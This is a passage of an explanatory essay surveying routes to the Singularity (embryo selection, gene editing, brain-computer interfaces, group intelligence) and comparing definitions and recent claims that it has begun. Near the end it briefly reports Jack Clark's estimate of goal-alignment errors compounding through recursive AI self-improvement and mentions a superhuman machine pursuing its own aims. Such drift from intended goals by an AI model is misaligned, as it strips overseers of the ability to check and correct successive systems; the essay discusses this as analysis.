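Companies started screening embryos while the scientific argument continued. Biopolitical Times' *Polygenic Traits, Human Embryos, and Eugenic Dreams* reports that Genomic Prediction, a company co-founded by the physicist Stephen Hsu, announced it had already screened embryos with polygenic scores. The first baby from a screened embryo was born in 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, Genomic Prediction now ranks embryos with a health score, while its competitor Herasight uses an index of expected longevity. In a trial of Herasight's index on twenty embryos, the healthiest had an expected gain of 1.66 years. Herasight and another company, Nucleus Genomics, also sell predictions of IQ.

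In *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening*, Herasight says its scores for 17 diseases are ready for use on embryos. Independent researchers are more cautious. *Foretelling the Future* (2025), a review of embryo testing, calls polygenic screening experimental and says that most of the evidence comes from models rather than births. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* tested breast-cancer scores on embryos from couples already having genetic tests. The embryo chosen by score and the one chosen by the usual visual grading of quality typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and the study advises against routine use of the scores on their own.

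The oldest child born after polygenic screening is about six, so nobody can yet compare a predicted adult IQ with a real one.

### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Selection would become much more powerful if each round could build on the last. Farmers do this by breeding from their best animals. In 2009 Shulman described a way to do it with human cells, which *Iterated embryo selection*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a possible path to superintelligence. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes the procedure from his later paper with Bostrom:

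1. Test a number of embryos and select those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn the cells into sperm and eggs, which should take six months or less.
3. Combine these to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large, then implant an embryo.

The gains accumulate because each round starts from a higher average, and making new sperm and eggs reshuffles the genes, which creates new differences to select from. Ten rounds would take about five years and gain 115 points at 11.5 points a round, or 27 at 2.7 points a round. Both totals are optimistic because selection gradually uses up the variation it depends on. Breeding from a few embryos also causes inbreeding, so the laboratory would need many donors or would have to use some of its selection to remove harmful genes. With many donors, the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised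 them.

Benson-Tilsen prefers a related method that selects cells as they divide to form eggs or sperm. He estimates it could raise a polygenic score by ten standard deviations for very roughly $100,000. He assumes a third of this would carry over to IQ, a gain of 50 points. But a third is about the score's accuracy in predicting IQ differences between unrelated people. If only half of that accuracy reflects the direct effect of genes, as Lin and colleagues' results suggest, the gain would be 25 points.

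A score ten standard deviations above average is also far above any that researchers have observed. By chance, it would occur about once in 10²³ people, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found that prediction stays linear up to three standard deviations, which is encouraging but less than a third of the way to ten. Thousands of variants that are harmless in ordinary combinations might cause harm when one person carries them all.

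Supporters of repeated embryo selection can point to meat chickens, which at eight weeks are now more than four times as heavy as those of the 1950s. This shows that selection can move a trait far beyond its original range. However, the birds also ended up with weak legs and overworked hearts, even though breeders could weigh the adults in every generation and correct their mistakes. Repeated embryo selection would produce no adults to check between rounds.

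The main missing component is a reliable way to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Researchers have done this in mice, and the resulting eggs have produced healthy pups. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making 82 human eggs with DNA from skin cells. About 9% of them developed into early embryos after fertilisation, and these had abnormal chromosomes. The method also requires a donated egg for every egg it makes, so it wouldn't supply the large numbers that repeated selection needs.

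Benson-Tilsen thinks the bottleneck is epigenetic. Cells carry chemical marks that control which genes are active, and an egg or sperm needs the right marks for an embryo to develop normally. Nobody fully understands what those marks should be or how to put them on a cell grown in a dish.

### Editing genes

Selection can only choose among variants that the parents or donors already have. Editing could add any variant, including rare ones, and wouldn't require dozens of embryos. But the strongest variant in one large 2015 study was worth only about half an IQ point, so a gain of 50 points would take at least a hundred edits, and more in practice because the other variants have smaller effects. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* adds that editing requires knowing which variants cause differences in intelligence. A polygenic score can use a variant that has no effect itself but is near one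 that does, whereas editing the first variant would achieve nothing.

Gene editing in medicine is still limited to single changes. In 2025, American doctors treated a baby with a rare liver disease by correcting one faulty letter in his DNA. Editing an adult's brain for intelligence would mean making many changes in billions of cells behind the blood-brain barrier. Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates a maximum gain of two or three standard deviations, since many of the relevant genes act in childhood and many cells would never receive the edits.

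Some startups now plan to edit embryos. Preventive announced in October 2025 that it had raised nearly $30 million to find out whether this can be safe, and Manhattan Genomics has similar plans. Both say they want to prevent disease, not raise intelligence. US law bars the FDA from considering a trial that would lead to a birth. In May 2025, three international organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

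Funding for human enhancement itself is tiny compared with funding for AI. One philanthropic fund planned to give $2 million to $4 million to human self-enhancement projects in 2026, which would pay for very little time in a large AI data centre.

### Whether the easy gains run out

Robin Hanson has a general argument against runaway enhancement. People will start with the easiest ways to make themselves smarter. Each success will make them a little better at achieving the next, but the next will also be harder. As with AI research, progress speeds up only if ability grows faster than difficulty.

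The record so far fits his argument. Schooling, better nutrition and removing lead from petrol were relatively easy, and rich countries have already had most of the benefit. Embryo selection also has diminishing returns. With a perfect predictor, choosing the best of 10 embryos gains 11.5 IQ points, expanding the choice to 100 adds 7.3, and expanding it to 1,000 adds another 5.5. Once you have tested 100 embryos, the chance that the next one is the best so far is about 1%.

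A supporter of genetic methods could reply that one item on the list is very large. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, and everyone has the less favourable version of many of them. Repeated selection could collect the better versions without needing a new idea in each round.

This is a good argument that a smarter-than-human person is possible. It doesn't show that an intelligence explosion would follow, because the supply of useful variants is finite. After using them up, the enhanced people would need to invent new ones, and they would face Hanson's list again.

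### Safety and ethics

Genes that raise intelligence may have other effects. Some variants linked to high IQ are also linked to anorexia, according to AFHU, an American charity that supports the Hebrew University, in a notice about Karavani and colleagues' study. Companies can score embryos for several traits at once and reject those with high risks, though an embryo that does well on one trait may do badly on another. The commercial developer that keeps its scoring method secret found that children with high scores had fewer symptoms of attention disorders and did not have more autistic traits. These children were nine or ten, however, and anorexia usually begins later.

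Editing can also damage DNA in the wrong place. Supporters answer that a laboratory could edit stem cells first, sequence their full genomes, and discard the faulty cells before making an embryo. That would catch many errors in the DNA, but it would miss correct edits that have unexpected effects. Choosing among natural embryos avoids these problems because it doesn't change any DNA.

Another objection is that a child can't consent to an experiment on their genome. Benson-Tilsen accepts this as a disadvantage compared with methods for adults, and suggests that parents could also select for exceptional health and sanity. A company that promised a genius is responsible for the result in a way that parents who leave it to chance are not, even though no child consents to the genes they get.

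The title of the Biopolitical Times article links embryo scoring to eugenics, the movement whose supporters sterilised people they considered unfit. Defenders reply that free choice by parents is very different from government compulsion. Unequal access is another concern. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* predicts that if today's fertility patients were the only people who could choose from hundreds of embryos, their children would dominate the next generation's elite.

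Public funding could reduce that inequality, and everyone could benefit from an enhanced person's discoveries. But the commercial developer's score has only 66% of its usual effect among African American children and 59% among children of East Asian descent, so free access wouldn't benefit everyone equally until researchers had better data. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* (Bostrom and Roache, 2008) argues for having this debate before the technology arrives, in case that happens within the lifetime of people alive now.

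### Twenty years per generation

Even if every technical problem were solved tomorrow, the children would still need time to grow up. A child conceived at the start of 2027 would be 17 or 18 in 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, and would probably not be doing original research until around 2050. That is slightly later than 2047, the year by which surveyed AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task.

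The delay matters even more for a feedback loop, because it sets the generation time:

| Method | Time for one round | Time for ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection in ordinary families | About 25 years | About 250 years |
| Repeated selection in the laboratory | About 6 months | About 5 years, plus 20 for the child to grow up |
| AI that needs a new three-month training run each time | About 3 months | About 2.5 years |

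Repeated selection looks almost as fast as AI in this table, but an embryo can't help to improve the selection method the way an improved AI can help to design its successor. Researchers would have to wait for the embryo to become an adult scientist, and they would need about twenty years to learn whether their predictor had worked. A loop in which smarter people make still smarter people therefore takes at least two decades per round, however quickly the laboratory works.

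Benson-Tilsen thinks there is probably enough time, because he doubts confident predictions that AGI is close. He also supports slowing AI down, but argues that a delay only helps if people use it to find a way out, which for him means making smarter people. On that view, biological augmentation is more a reason to postpone AI than a rival to it. If AI companies don't slow down, only augmentation that works on adults could matter in time. The adult methods for now are weak drugs, gene editing that can't yet reach enough of the brain, and implants.

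## Brain-computer interfaces as the route

Implants could work on adults, so this route avoids the twenty-year wait for an enhanced child to grow up. A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or does both. People want such a device for different reasons, which public discussion often runs together:

- to restore a lost ability, such as speech after paralysis
- to let a healthy person exchange information with a computer faster than by typing or talking
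- to add to thought itself, for example with extra memory that works like the person's own

A brain-computer interface could produce smarter-than-human intelligence only by adding to a person's ability to think. Restoring someone's speech brings them back towards the ordinary human level, and a faster link to a computer doesn't make anyone cleverer, just as learning to touch-type doesn't. Nearly all the published results in people concern restoring lost abilities.

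### From Licklider to Merge Labs

The hope of joining minds to computers predates brain implants. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider predicted a partnership that would think as no human brain had ever thought. He had timed his own work and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, mostly by finding information and plotting graphs. Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart argued in *Augmenting Human Intellect* that tools shape what people can think. To show the effect of a bad tool, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. Both men wanted better screens, controls and programs, none of which required surgery, and Engelbart's laboratory later invented the computer mouse.

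Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016, wants a more direct connection between brains and computers. Scientific American reports that he sees the slowness of speech and writing as a "bandwidth problem". In *The Merge*, Vance describes Musk's hope that humans and machines will become one. Kurzweil's forecast that people will merge with machines depends on a similar connection, made with nanobots.

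Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded Merge Labs, a rival to Neuralink, in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the startup's long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) puts its first funding round at $252 million. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*, Merge Labs is the best-funded American brain-computer interface company after Neuralink but is still in an early research phase.

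### How an interface turns spikes into words

Neurons signal one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Electrodes in the brain pick up the spikes of nearby neurons, and a program called a decoder translates them into commands. Researchers train the decoder on examples where they know what the person was trying to do.

Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, built a decoder for a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. It worked as follows:

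1. She tried to say a sentence while electrodes recorded from an area that controls the mouth and throat.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimated how likely she was to be making each of the sounds of English.
3. A language model combined these estimates with the probability of different word sequences and chose the most likely sentence.

The network got about one sound in five wrong, but the language model could correct many of the mistakes. If a sound might be "c" or "g", for instance, "the cat sat" is a much more likely sentence than "the gat sat".

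This decoder read attempted movements, not ideas. The team had also put electrodes in part of Broca's area, which textbooks associate with producing language, and found almost no useful information there.

An interface writes signals to the brain by passing small currents through electrodes to make neurons fire. Sharlene Flesher and colleagues (2021) stimulated the cortex of a paralysed man to give him a sense of touch while he controlled a robotic arm with his brain. With this added, the median time he took to grasp and move objects fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* points out that speech interfaces don't yet send signals back to the brain in this way.

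### Speech and typing

The longest test of a speech interface involved one man with ALS, Casey Harrell (UC Davis Health, *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS*, 2026). Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* that he used the interface, which has 256 electrodes, for more than 3,800 hours at home. He communicated nearly two million words at an average of 56 words per minute and kept a full-time job. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to connect the equipment.

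The accuracy above 99% given in reports of the study comes from tests in which he tried to voice sentences shown on a screen, at about 31 words per minute rather than 56. When he only mouthed the words, he was faster but the decoder made more mistakes. In daily use, he rated 53% of sentences as completely correct and fixed another 13% himself. A further 26% were mostly correct, and about 8% were wrong.

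Other teams have tried different methods. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* describes a system that reached 78 words per minute with one participant, though a quarter of the words were wrong. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes an interface that decodes attempted finger movements on an ordinary keyboard layout.

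| System | Participants | Words per minute | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, trying to speak aloud | 1 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Fastest speech system in the review | 1 | 78 | 25% |
| Card and colleagues, trying to speak aloud | 1 | 31 | Under 1% |
| Card and colleagues, mouthing silently | The same man | 50 | 3.5% |
| Attempted typing | 2 (the faster one's result) | 22 | 1.6% |

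People speak at about 160 words per minute in ordinary conversation, twice as fast as even the fastest of these systems. The systems can greatly improve the lives of people who can't speak, but other people would communicate more slowly with them than by talking.

More electrodes should reduce the errors. When Willett and colleagues reanalysed their data, they found that each doubling of the number of electrodes cut the word error rate by about 43%. They had decoded signals from 128 electrodes. If the trend continued up to 1,024, an error rate of 23.8% would fall to about 4.4%, but the participant would still have to form the words one at a time.

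### Cursor control and the number of patients

Researchers usually measure cursor control in bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely. In a common test, the participant selects highlighted squares on a grid:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds

N is the number of squares. On a grid of 36, each correct selection is worth about 5.1 bits. Harrell averaged 2.9 bits per second, which would mean one correct selection every 1.8 seconds on such a grid.

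Neuralink reports higher speeds. Its first patient reached 9.51 bits per second with only about 15% of his electrodes working, according to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* on the fan site ElonX. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) relays the company's statement that healthy people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse and that one patient passed 10 in his first week. These are the company's own figures, and scores depend heavily on the test. In a different pointing task, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found about 5 to 6 bits per second for the mouse and less than 0.5 for Brainfingers, a device that needs no surgery.

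In 2024, Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* quoted Musk's prediction that Neuralink would beat the world record "by orders of magnitude" in the coming years. So far, its best patients have roughly matched the speed of a person using a computer mouse. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits per second for Paradromics' own implant, but that benchmark measures how much information the device can carry, not how fast a person can communicate with it.

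Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads. Many stopped working in the first patient after threads pulled out of his brain. The company says later changes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that the device has caused no serious harm. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by 25 November, when it announced that the US regulator had approved a "pivotal" trial, the kind that companies use to seek approval for sale. Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk* reported that Musk had said he would start high-volume production in 2026. The new trial is for people with ALS, so it won't test whether an implant can make a healthy person smarter. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) says it will focus on whether the implant makes participants more independent in daily life.

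### Ten bits per second

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubts that healthy people would gain much from brain implants. Surgery risks infection and bleeding, and our eyes and hands already connect us to computers. The eyes send the brain millions of bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting this information. Bostrom thinks the slow part is making sense of the information once it reaches the brain.

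Two neuroscientists at Caltech have since collected measurements that bear on this. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, ask how many alternatives a person can choose between in a given time. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

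Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate perception from movement, to test whether slow fingers could explain this number. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so taking one in requires 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, though he barely had to move. He then took slightly longer to solve it. If his hands were much slower than his mind, solving the cube should have taken far longer than studying it.

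In a dozen activities, from memorising cards to playing StarCraft, people process about 5 to 50 bits of information per second, while their senses take in about a billion bits per second. By the formula used for typing, Harrell's 56 words per minute is 4.7 bits per second, and ordinary speech is 13.

These figures support Bostrom, but "ten" is only a rough average. Zheng and Meister list English narration at about 13 bits per second and speech in 17 languages at 39. The two figures differ because the underlying studies estimate the information in speech differently. Reading, at 28 to 45 bits per second, is also several times faster than typing. A better interface could therefore bring a real gain, though not a thousandfold one. Suppose you work with an AI model for an hour and spend 15 minutes of it typing and reading. A perfect interface would save at most those 15 minutes, which would make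 you a third faster.

Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, has a commercial reason to dispute the estimate, but he largely accepts it. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he says that even an interface with access to all your thoughts could send everything you want to do through a 100-bit-per-second modem from 1959. He still defends high-capacity implants, because an implant has to record a lot of brain activity to find a simple intention, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. He adds that people who have lost their sight want to see again, not just to hear a description of what is in front of them.

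The estimate of ten bits per second is weaker evidence against implants that improve thinking itself, because it doesn't measure the quality of people's choices. A beginner and a grandmaster both pick one chess move from about thirty legal ones, which is roughly five bits, but the grandmaster's moves are much better. An implant that improved memory or reasoning could make someone far more intelligent without raising their output above ten bits per second.

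### Whether a brain could learn a new channel

Supporters of implants can reply that the brain might adapt to a connection it didn't evolve with. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve, provide some evidence. They have only about twenty electrodes and at first sound strange to many users, yet most adults who lost their hearing learn to understand speech through them. This shows that an adult brain can learn to interpret artificial signals, but the implant's signals travel along an existing nerve to areas that already process sound.

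The link between the two halves of the brain is a more ambitious model for an interface. It contains about 200 million nerve fibres, and the halves normally work as one mind. An external processor connected that closely might also become part of someone's thinking. But the halves develop together, and the link has about 200,000 times as many fibres as Neuralink's implant has electrodes.

Experiments on monkeys suggest that new connections would take practice. Patrick Sadtler and colleagues (2014) let monkeys move a cursor with their brain activity, then changed which patterns of activity moved it in which direction. The monkeys adapted within hours if they could reuse patterns their neurons already produced, but struggled if they needed new ones. Emily Oby and colleagues (2019) found that monkeys could learn to produce new patterns over several days.

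Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) tested the closest thing to a thought-enhancing implant in people. Their participants had epilepsy and already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories. The team recorded the activity that accompanied successful recall and played similar patterns back during a memory test. Short-term memory improved by about 37% over each person's baseline. The effect was large, but the group was small and many people with epilepsy have poor memories to begin with, so the result doesn't show that the method could take anyone beyond the healthy human range.

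Downloading a skill would be harder still. Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else would work only if it matched the recipient's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might speed up practice without replacing it. Bostrom similarly argues that knowledge would be hard to transfer because each brain represents concepts in its own way. But Jiang accepts that the brain may contain a stream of plans or meanings that runs faster than behaviour. Existing measurements can't rule this out, because they all depend on what people do with their bodies.

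Researchers can look for spare capacity by giving people an interface while their hands are busy. Christian Penaloza and Shuichi Nishio (2018) asked 15 volunteers to balance a ball on a board with both hands while controlling a third, robotic arm through electrodes on the scalp. Eight managed both tasks well. But the arm only had to grasp or release a bottle, so the extra output was tiny. The evidence would be stronger if a person's combined output rate through hands, voice and implant kept rising with practice and none of the three slowed down.

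To test whether an implant improves thinking, researchers would need two groups of healthy volunteers with access to the same AI model, one through an implant and the other through a screen and keyboard. Both groups would train for months and then work on unfamiliar problems. If the implant group did clearly better, the direct connection would be adding something. Equal results would mean that people could get the same benefit from the AI without surgery. The trial would be hard to justify today because it would expose healthy people to brain surgery for an unproven gain.

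### People and machines as one group

Superhuman intelligence might instead belong to a group of people and computers, even if no member is exceptional. This was one of Vinge's four routes, and Engelbart had worked towards it since the 1960s. He wanted teams to use their tools to build better tools and then repeat the process, which he called bootstrapping. It resembles recursive self-improvement, except that people take part in every round.

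The members could communicate by ordinary means or through their brains. BrainNet, a 2019 experiment by Rajesh Rao's group at the University of Washington, connected people in groups of three to play a game like Tetris. Two players could see where the falling block had to go, and they sent a yes or no to the third. For a yes, a magnetic pulse to the third player's brain produced a flash of light, and for a no, there was no flash. This was slower and less reliable than speech, with five groups choosing correctly 81% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%.

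Better links wouldn't remove the limit that Zheng and Meister describe. If 100 people spoke at 13 bits per second, anyone following the other 99 would have to absorb about 1,300 bits per second, or 26 times the highest rate on their list. Large groups therefore have to divide the work and summarise the results, which AI could help with.

To measure a group's intelligence, you have to decide what to compare it with. In 1999 more than 50,000 people voted over the internet on moves against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov won after 62 moves, so the group was less capable than the best individual, but it played far better than a typical member could have alone. Since some companies already outperform any individual, a fairer test would compare the group with the best conventional organisation of the same size.

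A connected group would also have to do well at more than one kind of task. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, much as individuals do on intelligence tests. A group's general score across the tasks was only weakly related to the average intelligence of its members. Researchers could use a harder set of tasks to test whether a new way of connecting people raises that score, and whether the score keeps rising as the group grows.

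If the group includes AI, the test should also compare it with the AI working alone. Vinge had suggested letting mixed teams into chess tournaments, and in 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won such a tournament, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs tended to do worse when making decisions, often because people overruled good advice or accepted bad advice, but they tended to do better when creating text or images.

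## Where the definitions predict different things, and the claims that it has begun

If a connected group of people and machines became superhuman while the world economy kept growing at 3% a year, Vinge would call this the Singularity, Hanson would see nothing unusual in the growth figures, and Kurzweil would say his own threshold was still years away. People who argue about whether the Singularity has begun are often watching for different events.

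### Five definitions compared

Five of the meanings lead to predictions that somebody could check:

| | Smarter-than-human minds (Singularity Institute) | Limit to prediction (Vinge) | Intelligence explosion (Good, Chalmers) | Accelerating technology (Kurzweil) | Jump in economic growth (Hanson, Nordhaus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of growth | Any | Any | Gains that don't shrink too fast from round to round | Exponential or faster | A faster exponential, or growth that keeps speeding up |
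| How sudden | Any | Probably a surprise | Months to decades | Gradual | About five years for Hanson, perhaps decades for others |
| Can anyone date it? | Only roughly | Vinge guessed 2005 to 2030 | Not without knowing the returns to research | Yes, 2045 | Hanson says within about a century |
| Does it need superintelligence? | No, one mind clearly smarter than any human is enough | Yes | Not at the start, but it leads there | Yes, largely in the form of enhanced humans | No |
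| What becomes of humans | Left open | Unknowable in detail | Depends on what the machines want | They merge with machines | Wages soar, or people live off what they own |
| What would count against it | All four routes stall below the best humans | Humans forecast a superhuman world in detail | AI does all AI research and progress slows down | Computing stops getting cheaper exponentially | AI can do nearly all work and growth stays near 3% |

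Kurzweil's prediction is the easiest to prove wrong, because he named a year and a quantity. Someone who expects smarter-than-human minds can always say that the minds are late, so only a very long stall on every route would count against the idea. Nobody can test the claimed limit to prediction until such minds exist.

The fate of humans is most worrying under an intelligence explosion. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) reports a simple calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Suppose developers have a method of giving an AI the right goals that is 99.9% accurate, and every AI uses it on its successor. After 50 generations the accuracy falls to about 95%, and after 500 to about 60%. Errors might not multiply this way, because later systems could catch some earlier mistakes. But a fast explosion would leave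 people little time to check each generation before the next one arrived.

### Why the strong claims conflict

Yudkowsky illustrates the conflict between his three schools with a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. This contradicts the strong version of Vinge's view, because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superhuman mind. It also contradicts the strong version of the intelligence explosion, in which progress would be far faster than Moore's law predicts once the researchers think at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

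The horizon and the explosion conflict, though Yudkowsky doesn't spell this out. The strong explosion claim is a forecast that superhuman minds will keep designing better minds until they reach superintelligence. If those minds were absolutely unpredictable, nobody could know that, because the first of them might decide to stop, like Good's selfish machine.

Some of these conflicts are harder to resolve than others. Kurzweil could reconcile his smooth curve with an explosion, since he thinks self-improving machines will continue the old trend. But he fitted that trend to a century in which humans did the research. The horizon definition creates a conflict only because of the word "absolutely". Without it, you could expect minds to improve very quickly and still have no idea what they would invent.

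The core claims, by contrast, can all be true at once. For example, AI might pass the best human scientists in 2035, with each improvement in AI leading to an average of 0.8 further improvements of the same size. One improvement would lead to 0.8 more, then 0.64, and so on, for a total of five including the first. Advances in technology would have produced further advances, smarter-than-human minds would have made the future different in kind, and smarter minds would have built still smarter ones. But the strong explosion claim would be false, because the chain reaction would die out. People also might not have been able to predict the year 2035 by extending a curve.

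The core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky says, because faster progress brings smarter minds sooner and smarter minds speed up progress. But none implies another. For example, technology could keep accelerating for a century without producing a mind smarter than a human's.

### Which routes lead to which Singularity

Each of the four routes could satisfy some definitions and not others:

| Route | Smarter-than-human minds | Limit to prediction | Intelligence explosion | Kurzweil's threshold by 2045 | Jump in economic growth |
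|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes, if returns to research stay high | Possible | Yes, if AI takes over nearly all tasks |
| Whole-brain emulation | Yes, once the copies run fast or someone improves them | Partly, because the minds stay human | Only if the copies find a way to build better minds | Unlikely to arrive in time | Yes, even with copies at normal speed |
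| Biological augmentation | Yes | Hardly at first | Only at twenty years or more per round | No | Unlikely |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Only if they add to thought itself | Less for the users than for everyone else | Only at several years per round | Yes in Kurzweil's plan, but nothing close to it exists | Unlikely |

A thousand enhanced children who grew up to be smarter than anyone alive today would satisfy the Singularity Institute's definition. Even if they greatly improved the method that produced them, each cycle of the feedback loop would still take as long as a child takes to grow up. They would probably not create much of a prediction horizon either, because they could explain their ideas to colleagues, as brilliant scientists already do.

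Emulation could produce the opposite result, an economic Singularity without anyone smarter than a good engineer. If companies copied the minds of ordinary engineers and ran them at ordinary speed, the economy might grow as fast as Hanson expects.

In Yudkowsky's example of an intelligence explosion, people whose brains have been improved by brain-computer interfaces use them to design the next generation of interfaces. Each round would require surgery and clinical trials, though, and Neuralink took ten years from its founding to get approval for a pivotal trial. Such a loop could still be worth having, but it would be slow enough for people to follow.

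Only AI could plausibly satisfy all five definitions within a few decades. It is also the only route that the recent announcements rely on.

### A smooth climb: Altman and Hassabis

In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay posted on 10 June 2025, Sam Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." That sentence uses the language of two schools, but he went on to describe the curve of the third. He said progress is "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, and "the singularity happens bit by bit". Yudkowsky calls this mixture "Singularity paste".

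Altman's argument is mostly about acceleration. He described several self-reinforcing loops, in which AI tools help researchers build better AI, income from AI pays for more data centres, and robots may soon build more robots. These are close to the three loops that Davidson and his colleagues analyse. Altman called the use of AI tools in research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and said it was not the same as an AI rewriting its own code without help. Fortune (2025) nevertheless took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

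He clearly didn't mean a limit to prediction, because the essay is full of predictions. He expected systems that could work out new insights in 2026, perhaps robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027, and a 2030s in which people still love their families and swim in lakes. The first forecast has come true, at least in mathematics, which would have taken luck if the world had already passed Vinge's horizon by June 2025.

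Thirteen months later, Altman dropped most of the qualifications. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast released on 25 July 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). ABC described this as a threshold at which AI can improve itself, but the remarks it quoted don't mention self-improvement. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* gives more of the interview, in which he said that AI had followed an exponential curve with no single defining moment. So he was still describing acceleration, but no longer the "larval" self-improvement he had described earlier.

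Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a more modest claim when he closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". In an interview for Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he said he uses the word for "the era that we're in". His evidence was that AI agents had started to work, that AI could now write code properly, and that parts of science and mathematics were speeding up. He also said that AGI would have to understand the physical world, and he treated AGI as something still to come. In this sense, the claim is hard to dispute because an era has no threshold, and it implies little about what will happen next.

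### A start date: the Collison brothers

Stripe, a payments company, dates the start of the Singularity to 1 January 2026. Patrick Collison, who founded Stripe with his brother John, opened its annual conference on 29 April by calling that day "day 119 of the singularity", according to The Blaze's *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year* (2026). He confirmed the start date on stage the next day. The brothers repeated it in a letter to investors on 19 August, which Axios obtained (*Scoop*, 2026). In the letter, the Singularity means a major inflection point in long-term trends.

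According to the key sentence, quoted in TechSpot (2026), the Singularity is "a fuzzy and perhaps already overworked term", but Stripe "decided" that it began on 1 January and has operated on that basis since. A company can plan for a new era, as it might plan for a recession, without having established that one has begun.

The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* reports that the letter's reasons include a sharp rise in the rate at which people start companies and a world that is getting harder to predict. The first belongs to the economic meaning, and the second sounds like Vinge's. But Vinge meant that the world would be hard to predict because greater minds would make the decisions, and a war or a change in trade policy can also make it harder to predict.

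Stripe's own growth doesn't show much either. Axios reports that businesses on its platform took $1.9 trillion in payments in 2025, up 34%. Patrick Collison estimates, with caveats, that this was about 1.6% of world output. Even if none of the growth came at the expense of other companies, it would have added only about 0.4 percentage points to world economic growth. That growth also came in the year before day one.

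The brothers' guests on 30 April were the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who both work at Meta. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, Friedman agrees that the Singularity has begun but calls this "the slow part", because every improvement still depends on researchers who hold meetings, make mistakes and sleep. He expects progress to accelerate when AI takes over their work, so he is describing a Singularity that started before the intelligence explosion.

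Gross compared AI to China's entry into the world economy, which he called the last time the world had connected itself to a cheaper superintelligence. This is collective intelligence in a very loose sense. If China counted, the Singularity would have happened around 2001, when the country joined the World Trade Organization, and growth statistics in most other countries could still have looked ordinary. Gross seemed aware of the problem, saying, "We don't really know what a singularity is."

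### Superintelligence in mathematics: Musk and LeCun

Elon Musk has repeatedly announced the Singularity. On 23 February 2025 he wrote that we were "on the event horizon of the singularity", in a post that Klainerman quotes. That July, at the launch of his company's Grok 4 model, he spoke of an "intelligence Big Bang", according to Windows Central's *Elon Musk says we're in the "intelligence big bang"*. In January 2026 he posted that we had entered the Singularity. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* mentions another post from a few weeks before Altman's interview.

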